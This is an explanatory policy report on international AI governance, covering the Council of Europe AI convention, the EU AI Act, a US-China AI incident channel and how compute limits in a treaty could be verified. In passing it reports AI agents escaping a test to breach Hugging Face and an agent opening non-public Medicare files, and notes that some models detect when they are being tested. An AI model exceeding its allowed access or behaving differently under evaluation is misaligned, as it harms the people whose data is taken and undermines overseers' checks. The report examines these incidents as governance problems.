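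The negotiators disagreed most about private companies and national security. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a state opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them, and Britain, Canada and Japan backed this position.

The Americans wanted the treaty to cover national security. They argued that governments with poor human-rights records should not be able to join while exempting their security services. But EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the EU's own AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. In the final text, each side got the exemption it cared about most.

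The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States signed that day, along with seven smaller states (Eunews (2024)). The Council of Europe counts all G7 members among the signatories, though it counts France, Germany and Italy through the EU's signature.

A signatory has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, which it can end by making clear that it will not join. It can't choose which articles will bind it. The only reservation the treaty allows lets a federal state limit its duties to those its central government can carry out.

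States that didn't help negotiate the treaty can't sign it. Kenya and Singapore, for example, must wait until it enters into force, and will then need an invitation that every existing party agrees to.

### What a state must do

Suppose a city uses an AI system to help decide who receives housing benefit. Under the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024), the state must have measures in place so that:

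- officials assess and reduce the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, keep records, and test the system before first use where appropriate
- a rejected applicant can get enough information to contest the decision and has an effective way to complain
- applicants know, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine
- an independent body with adequate powers and resources oversees compliance

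The state must also protect privacy and equality. It must consider whether to ban any uses of AI that it thinks are incompatible with human rights, but it doesn't have to ban any.

According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, the drafters wanted states to apply existing human rights to AI, using new laws or ones they already had, and did not intend to create new rights. To help with the risk assessments, the Council and Britain's Alan Turing Institute developed a voluntary method called HUDERIA. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course on it in June 2025.

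The treaty's duties are strict for public authorities and for companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must "address" the risks but can choose how. It can apply the treaty's principles directly to these companies, as Norway has promised to do, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act. Under the explanatory report, voluntary measures are also acceptable, so a government could try to rely on something like the Seoul commitments, in which each company sets its own thresholds.

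### Which frontier risks the treaty reaches

The convention does not cover national defence. A state may leave out activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

| Situation | Does the convention reach it? |
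|---|---|
| A police force uses a biased model in ordinary criminal investigations | Yes |
| A company sells a model that criminals use to attack hospitals | Partly: the state must address risks to human rights, but may choose voluntary measures |
| Agents escape from a company's internal test | Only if the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law; the state then chooses the measures |
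| An intelligence agency uses a model for hacking | The state may exempt it if it protects national security |
| An army uses AI to choose targets | No |
| Two governments race to train more capable models | No, the treaty sets no limit on capability or training compute |

The Hugging Face breach would be a hard case for the research exemption. OpenAI was testing a model it never planned to release, which favours applying the exemption. But the agents obtained private data, so a lawyer could argue that the test interfered with the right to privacy. Even if that argument succeeded, the treaty would place the duty on the state, not on OpenAI, and the United States has not ratified it.

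Parties must exchange relevant information about risks "as appropriate", including risks that arise in research. That could support incident reporting, but the treaty does not set a deadline for warnings or define a serious incident.

The treaty would also be a poor place to put capability thresholds, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. But its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so willing states could negotiate a separate protocol on frontier AI. Members of the European Parliament have called for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

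### Domestic approval and entry into force

After signing, a government usually needs approval at home. In Britain, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Hoxtell thinks American ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump.

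The EU took almost a year to ratify the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission proposed ratification on 3 June 2025 in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified the convention at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Ratification was easier for the EU than for most signatories because it already had a detailed AI law.

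The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the last required ratification. If that ratification arrived on 10 March, for example, the wait would end on 10 June and the convention would enter into force on 1 July.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. If Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland ratified next, the treaty would have five ratifications but only two from Council members, so it would still need one more from a member. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 Council members outside the EU that have signed, including Britain,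 Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

In late October, the treaty still needed four more ratifications. Even if all four had arrived on 31 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

A party must submit its first report on how it applies the treaty to public bodies and companies within two years of joining. Reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have joined, which can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty. The Conference must agree its own rules by consensus within 12 months of the treaty's entry into force.

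### The EU AI Act

The EU's 27 members already share binding rules under the AI Act, an EU regulation that applies directly in every member state without ratification. A government that votes against such a law still has to obey it. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) point out in *Regulating AI from Europe* that lawmakers finished the Act at almost the same time as negotiators finished the convention. The Commission brought several of the Act's ideas into the treaty talks, including stricter duties for higher risks and supervised spaces for testing new systems.

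Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach that total in under 12 days.

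A developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

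These rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. An American company that wants European customers must therefore give the Commission information that Britain's AISI can only request. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It also gives the Commission little power over a model that is not offered in the EU, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

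In July 2026 the EU postponed another part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that these duties will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Developers of general-purpose models that were on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

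The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by early December and does not appear to have fined a frontier developer yet. EU competition cases against large technology companies often take years, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of whether it will use the powers. A better early test would be whether the Commission itself evaluates a model after a serious incident.

### Criticisms of the convention

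ECNL (2023), a European civil-society organisation, argued during the negotiations that a blanket exemption for national security was unjustified. Other human-rights treaties let states restrict rights on security grounds, but only if the restriction is clearly set out in law, necessary and proportionate. The drafters partly met this objection. Exempt activities must still comply with those treaties, and if a state uses a model for both security and welfare payments, the new agreement still covers its use for payments. The exemption therefore removes few existing rights. But it lets a state leave its intelligence agencies out of the new risk assessments and reports, and outsiders find secret uses of AI the hardest to check.

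The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* criticises the "get-out clause" for private companies. Governments accepted the clause largely to win American support, which looks like a poor trade if the United States never ratifies. The clause may still help win over Britain, Canada and Japan, which wanted the same flexibility.

Monitoring is weak as well. The Conference of the Parties is not a court and can't punish anyone, and a state can leave the treaty on about three months' notice. Supporters place more hope in national courts, which can use the treaty when they interpret existing rights, and in the European Court of Human Rights, which may do the same. The first states to ratify could also write strong reporting rules for the Conference, though Hoxtell warns that demanding disclosures might discourage other states from joining.

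Companies worry about having to follow different rules in every market. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes one market with detailed regulation, another with soft guidance and a third with only a national strategy. The convention puts no direct duties on companies, so it is not the main cause of these differences. According to Hoxtell, companies' attendance at the talks fell sharply after a draft came out in July 2023. The convention also does little to make the rules more alike, because it lets each state choose its own measures.

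The most obvious criticism of the convention is that only one party had ratified it after two years. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose work Portfolio's article draws on, calls it "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but governments can gain a good reputation by signing it without yet changing much at home. Some governments may also fear that the Conference will gradually narrow their freedom to regulate while their competitors stay outside the convention.

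The delay does not yet seem exceptional compared with the Council of Europe's earlier treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention. That treaty opened for signature in November 2001 under the same five-ratification rule and entered into force in July 2004, about 31 months later. The AI convention would match that if it received its remaining ratifications by the end of 2026. But the Budapest Convention already had three ratifications on its second anniversary, and the technology it dealt with was changing more slowly. The United States ratified it in 2006, so a signature can lead to ratification years later under a different political majority.

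### What a UN resolution can bind states to do

The UN General Assembly includes China, India and the other governments missing from the convention, but under the UN Charter its resolutions are generally recommendations that don't create legal duties for states. In March 2024 it adopted, without a vote, a non-binding resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

The Assembly has authority over the UN itself. It can create a body, appoint its members and decide how much each member state pays toward the UN's budget. It could therefore appoint the AI Panel even though the United States voted against the appointment, but it can't order the United States to give the Panel data from developers.

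A resolution can also lead to a treaty. In 1963 the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for outer space, and four years later the Outer Space Treaty made most of them binding on the states that joined. The United States and the Soviet Union supported both texts. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also began with an Assembly resolution, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Loop presents that treaty as a warning for AI.

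A rule becomes customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, when states generally follow it in practice and believe that the law requires them to. A resolution with nearly unanimous support can be evidence of that belief, but it can't replace the practice. States have so far done little about frontier AI that could count as settled practice.

The Security Council has more power, because it can bind every UN member when it acts under Chapter VII of the Charter. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it used that power to require all states to pass laws prohibiting terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to outlaw the use of AI to design biological weapons, the narrow ban that Amodei proposed to the Council in September. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States could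 each veto it.

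## Opening a channel with a rival government

Two rival governments can agree to warn each other about AI accidents without a treaty or a vote in the Security Council. The United States and China did this in September 2026, when they announced a dialogue on AI and an incident channel for such warnings. By early December, neither government appears to have published rules for the channel or confirmed that it was working.

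### What the two sides must settle

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, and some get into the computers of a Chinese power company. Nobody in Washington ordered this, but Chinese engineers see an intrusion coming from American servers. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A short message might prevent the mistake: "AI agents from an American company entered your network at 02:14. Our government did not order this. The company stopped them at 03:05. The addresses they used are listed below."

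Officials can send such a message quickly only if the two governments have already agreed which events count. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but officials could spend days arguing whether an intrusion is that serious. They could apply a factual test much faster, such as whether an AI system in one country has entered a government or infrastructure network in the other without permission. Neither government will report its own spying, so the definition would in practice cover accidents and crimes.

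Each side also needs someone on duty day and night who can reach its leaders, and a technical expert who can read a log. The person at the other end must be willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could promise to keep the channel open during a dispute, although nobody could enforce the promise.

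The deadline for warning a rival government should allow for how little anyone knows at first. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face breach until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the rules required a full report, the warning would come too late to calm the other government. A better rule might require a first notice within an hour of the government learning of an incident, even if the cause is unknown, and technical details within three days.

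The sender could list the internet addresses and stolen passwords that the agents used, the files they opened and whether any agents were still running. Those details should help the victim find the agents and shut them out. The sender would probably not reveal exactly how the agents got in until developers had fixed the flaw, because a rival could use the same method elsewhere.

A forged warning could cause a crisis by itself, and AI has made voices and documents easy to fake. Officials can exchange secret codes in person beforehand to authenticate messages. They can also send regular test messages and hold joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. A Tsinghua expert recommends such exercises, along with a communication mechanism for incidents, according to a summary by AI Safety China.

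The receiver's promises may be the hardest part to negotiate. A government that expects sanctions for admitting an accident will be tempted to keep quiet. The receiver could promise not to treat a warning as an admission that the sender was responsible, not to use the technical details in an attack, and to delay retaliation while the two sides compare evidence. It could still seek compensation.

A government could hack its rival deliberately and then blame a runaway agent. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a hotline could be "a step in the right direction", but that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking deliberately. A message alone can't provide that assurance, but the sender could add the developer's logs, which the victim could compare with its own. A forger would struggle to match records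 it had never seen, though a skilled one inside the victim's network might manage it.

### Two Cold War models

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. The hotline carried typed messages because leaders speaking through interpreters could misunderstand each other or answer too quickly.

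During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. An AI channel would similarly let a government explain actions that a rival might misread.

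The 1963 memorandum didn't define an emergency or oblige either government to send a warning. A separate agreement in 1971 required them to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war.

In 1972 the two countries signed an agreement on incidents at sea, because their warships and aircraft kept harassing and sometimes hitting each other. It set rules of conduct as well as a way to communicate:

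| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at sea, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Any emergency | Collisions, damage and other incidents between the two navies' ships and aircraft |
| Sender and receiver | The two governments' leaders, through staffed terminals | Commanders by signal; naval attachés in the two capitals |
| Speed | Open at all hours | Signals at once; usually three to five days' notice of actions that endanger ships or aircraft |
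| Technical detail | Left to the sender | Information about each incident |
| Authentication | Secret code tapes that each side delivered through its embassy | Known officers and agreed signals |
| Limits on behaviour | None | No simulated attacks on the other side's ships, among other rules |
| Upkeep | Hourly tests | Yearly review by naval officers |

The 1972 agreement is probably a better model for AI than the hotline. The hotline could help leaders after an accident, but the agreement's rules at sea made accidents less likely, and officers who met every year could raise small problems before they grew. An AI version might require developers to confirm before a hacking test that their agents can't reach the internet.

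An AI channel depends much more on what companies report than a naval channel does. An admiral usually knows where his ships are and can order them to turn, but a government may not know that a company on its territory is running a test.

### From Geneva to Washington

China and the United States first agreed to talk about AI at a summit in California in November 2023. Their envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024) described the meeting as an opening exchange of views. The Chinese foreign ministry listed AI risks and global governance among the subjects, according to *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2024).

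Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. China's science, internet and industry agencies played a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The same piece concluded that Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, while Washington treated it as a matter of national security and technology.

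Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap" (Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)). They had some reason for suspicion, since the United States was restricting China's access to chips at the time.

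In Peru six months later, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly, according to the White House statement quoted in Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. The statement did not provide for inspections or set a next step. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the talks as modest.

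The talks then stopped. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it continued after the change of president. Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem very interested.

In spring 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments, officials told the Los Angeles Times, and before Trump's visit to Beijing in May the two governments discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. After the visit, China's foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (CGTN, 2026). The preparations took all summer. In early September, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, still found it remarkable that the two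 leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side when the two governments met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. He proposed the alert system to a team under Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The two sides did not discuss American export limits on advanced chips, according to Reuters reporting carried in Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). Leaving chips out may have helped them avoid a repeat of Geneva.

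Bessent and He are mainly economic officials, and they were preparing a trade deal at the same meeting. They had the authority to get an agreement through quickly. But a finance ministry would be an unusual place to receive a cyber warning at night, and the governments have not said which agencies will run the channel.

### Two versions of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last day, and Tulsa Today reprinted the wording in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), a day later.

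| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

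The US and Chinese governments agree on almost everything except whether to call the technology "super intelligence". Asked about the term, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not confirm that Xi had agreed to adopt it. The disagreement is harmless for now because the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. It could matter if someone used the term in its older sense, AI far beyond human ability, to argue that an accident with an ordinary model didn't count as an incident. The rules could avoid this by defining incidents by what happened instead of by the type of technology.

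More importantly, neither text defines an incident, names a contact or sets a deadline. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. The governments may have agreed on these points privately, and some details, such as codes and contact numbers, should stay secret. But the definition of an incident should be public, because companies will need it to know what to report.

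The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to agree on a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could cover military AI, which the UN's scientific panel can't assess. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the AI dialogue a broader purpose, saying the presidents had agreed to use it to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)).

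### Shenzhen, and what came of it

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He said they had agreed to establish the alert channel, which suggests it was not yet running.

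Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate better against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The Chinese-language account doesn't mention the channel or the dialogue.

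The US government had not published its own account a day later, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. This is probably an exaggeration, because the Chinese account mentions no such agreement and Trump said at a press conference on 20 November only that the two countries could work together on safeguards.

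It is uncertain whether the promised November exchange took place. The presidents talked about AI that month, and their governments could count that as the exchange. But there is no public record of a separate meeting of experts, a test message, a named contact, or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected. A working channel could be secret, but governments usually like to announce a success, and both had an opportunity to do so in Shenzhen.

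Their next opportunity is the G20 summit in December, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. Both leaders said in September that they would meet there, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. They haven't published an AI agenda for it, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Officials could still use the meeting to publish a definition of an incident and announce a first test of the line, because neither step would need the other G20 members' approval.

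### What each government wants

Trump opposes global rules for AI because he thinks they would control or stifle an industry that America leads. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he acknowledged AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. But in September he had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

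An incident channel fits this position well because it involves two governments, creates no world body and doesn't slow any developer. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such talks. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The United States is meanwhile trying to keep its lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, Global Times (2026) reported. A Chinese company that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one in another country over the internet, and limits on remote access can prevent this. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

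Trump defended the restrictions after he got home, but he left open the sale of older chips and conceded that China would develop its own. He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should share information about accidents with a government that wants to hold China back. But rivals need a warning line more than friends do, and the Cold War hotline worked while both sides were building thousands of nuclear weapons and the West was restricting exports to the Soviet Union.

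The greater danger is that one side will use the channel as leverage. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. One was a regular meeting on safety at sea, the closest US-China equivalent of the 1972 arrangement. If China cut off the AI channel in response to new chip rules, both countries would be less safe.

China wants shared rules but has refused to slow AI development. Xi called for common governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes. These positions are compatible because a standard for testing models doesn't have to limit how quickly developers build them. A pause could preserve the American lead over China. The Chinese government also sees AI as a source of growth and has little reason to accept a slower pace while the United States rejects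 one.

China's largest institutional proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in Shanghai in July 2025. China wants the organisation to coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI, and has offered Shanghai as its headquarters. A government without frontier developers might gain training and cheaper technology by joining. It might also come to depend on Chinese companies' methods as the common standard, much as American allies depend on American models.

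The United States is very unlikely to join such a body, given Kratsios's objection to global governance. The body could therefore tell its members little about accidents at American companies, and they would still need another way to get warnings from the US government.

### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government found out on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The United States and Australia are close allies with many ways to contact each other, so the lack of a hotline can't explain the delay.

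| Part of the delay | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion until OpenAI learned of it | 44 to 74 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI; alerts on the portal |
| From then until Australia found out | 10 to 40 days | A deadline for OpenAI to report; a deadline for the US government to pass the warning on |

The ranges are wide because they allow for any date in August. Even so, more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. An exact copy of the US–China channel for Australia would not have shortened that part of the delay unless Australia had noticed the intrusion and asked about it.

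A reporting deadline would have helped with the rest. If OpenAI had been required to tell the US government within 24 hours, and the US government had been required to tell Australia within another 24, Australia would have heard by 2 September at the latest, 8 to 38 days earlier than it did. It would have been faster still for OpenAI to tell Australia directly. The most useful part of a notification system would therefore have been requiring the developer to report.

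The same delay between rivals could be much more dangerous. If the agent had entered a Chinese health portal and the Chinese government had noticed in June, it might have waited up to 12 weeks for an explanation. The channel should carry questions as well as warnings. China could send the addresses it had seen and ask whether they belonged to an American developer, and the US government could ask companies to search their logs. That might have cut the longest part of the delay to a few days. China would first have to admit that someone had got into its systems, which is another reason for the government receiving a message to promise confidentiality.

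A channel between Washington and Beijing would not automatically benefit governments outside it, such as Australia's. Those governments can ask both capitals to warn any country whose systems an AI agent has entered, and can offer to do the same in return. For most of them, an easy first step would be to establish a contact who can be reached at night in each country with frontier AI developers.

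## Checking that states keep to a limit

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 does not limit what either country can build, and it has no verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. A treaty limiting frontier AI would need both, because a state that could cheat unnoticed would be tempted to, and its rival would know this. No government appears to have published a draft of such a treaty, so the most detailed texts come from researchers and campaigners.

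### What the treaty would have to specify

Suppose two governments agree that no developer may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A developer could use 9 × 10²⁵ operations, stop, and then train the same model with 9 × 10²⁵ more, claiming that these were two separate runs. It could also rent chips in a country outside the treaty. The negotiators would have to write the limit to cover all the training a model ever receives, including training that a country's companies do abroad.

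Each government would then declare its large data centres and planned training runs by a fixed date. Declarations make cheating easier to prove, because inspectors who find a large undeclared data centre can show a breach without working out what its chips were doing.

The treaty would also have to specify who can demand an inspection, how soon inspectors can enter and how many visits a country must accept each year. Disagreement over these terms can prevent a treaty. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. The treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

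Governments should agree in advance how to respond to a breach, because a secret training run could finish while they argued. A company that exceeds the limit by 2% through a counting error shouldn't face the same penalty as a state with a hidden data centre. The parties also need a quick way to revise the limit. Requiring unanimity, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does for amendments, would be too slow.

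### Compute, capability or behaviour

Negotiators could base the threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model (compute), on what the model can do or on how it behaves. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would have preferred capability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training. A developer has to estimate the number of operations beforehand to know how many chips it needs, so inspectors can examine the plan and stop the run in time. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained on virus research could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

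A capability threshold targets dangerous capabilities directly, but testers can apply it only once the model exists, when someone could already steal the model. A state accused of crossing the threshold could also spend months disputing the result, because institutes can score the same model differently and some models can detect that they are being tested.

A ban on behaviour such as breaking out of a test environment or resisting shutdown would cover models of any size and be easy to explain to the public. But other states would often learn of a violation only after the harm, as Hugging Face did in July. Developers also can't yet guarantee that their models will never misbehave.

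A treaty can combine the three. In the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, inspectors would watch every training run above a certain size. An international body could order a pause if a model showed worrying capabilities or behaviour. This is probably the most workable arrangement, because inspectors can measure compute before they know anything else about a model.

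### A worked example

A chip such as Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for comparing AI hardware, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. To perform 10²⁶ operations, one chip would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 2.9 million days

A developer could therefore finish in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. Each chip would draw 1.4 kW, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of roughly 40 MW, about as much as 30,000 American homes use.

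Better algorithms reduce these numbers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After a year at that rate, the developer would need only 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, under 10,000 chips and about 13.5 MW. That run would be legal if the limit stayed at 10²⁶ operations. If governments lowered the limit to match, inspectors would have to find a data centre a third of the size.

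Published proposals set the ban anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a range that makes an enormous difference to inspectors:

| Limit (operations) | Chips for a 100-day run | Power | Chips for the same capability two years later | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 405 MW | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 MW | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 32 | 0.05 MW |

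According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. The data centre needed for the 10²⁶ run is well above that size at first, only just above it a year later and below it after two years. A cheat willing to take 300 days over the run instead of 100 would need fewer than 10,000 chips from the start, so its data centre could fall below that size sooner.

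Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself. A limit that inspectors can check today might become impossible to check after a single invention, so governments would need to watch research as well as data centres.

### Ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates two tasks: checking that declared computing is what its owner claims, and making sure that nobody is hiding more. Most methods are much better at one task than the other.

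Chip registers record who owns each chip and where it is. They work best for new chips, because production depends on so few companies. Besides TSMC, these include SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

Older chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for even after further work. A million chips like those in the example could finish the 10²⁶ run in three days if someone gathered them in one place. Smuggling widens the gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

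Analysts can also look for data centres in satellite images, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one, though there were only four smaller ones.

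Electricity records can reveal a possible AI data center by its large load, which hardly changes between day and night. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines, so someone still has to visit the suspicious sites.

Inspectors inside a building can tell immediately whether it is a data centre. They can compare the chips with the register and install cameras, but they can't tell what the chips are computing by looking at them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. False alarms would add to the work. If analysts screened 500 sites in a country and wrongly suspected 5% of them, inspectors would have to make 25 unnecessary visits.

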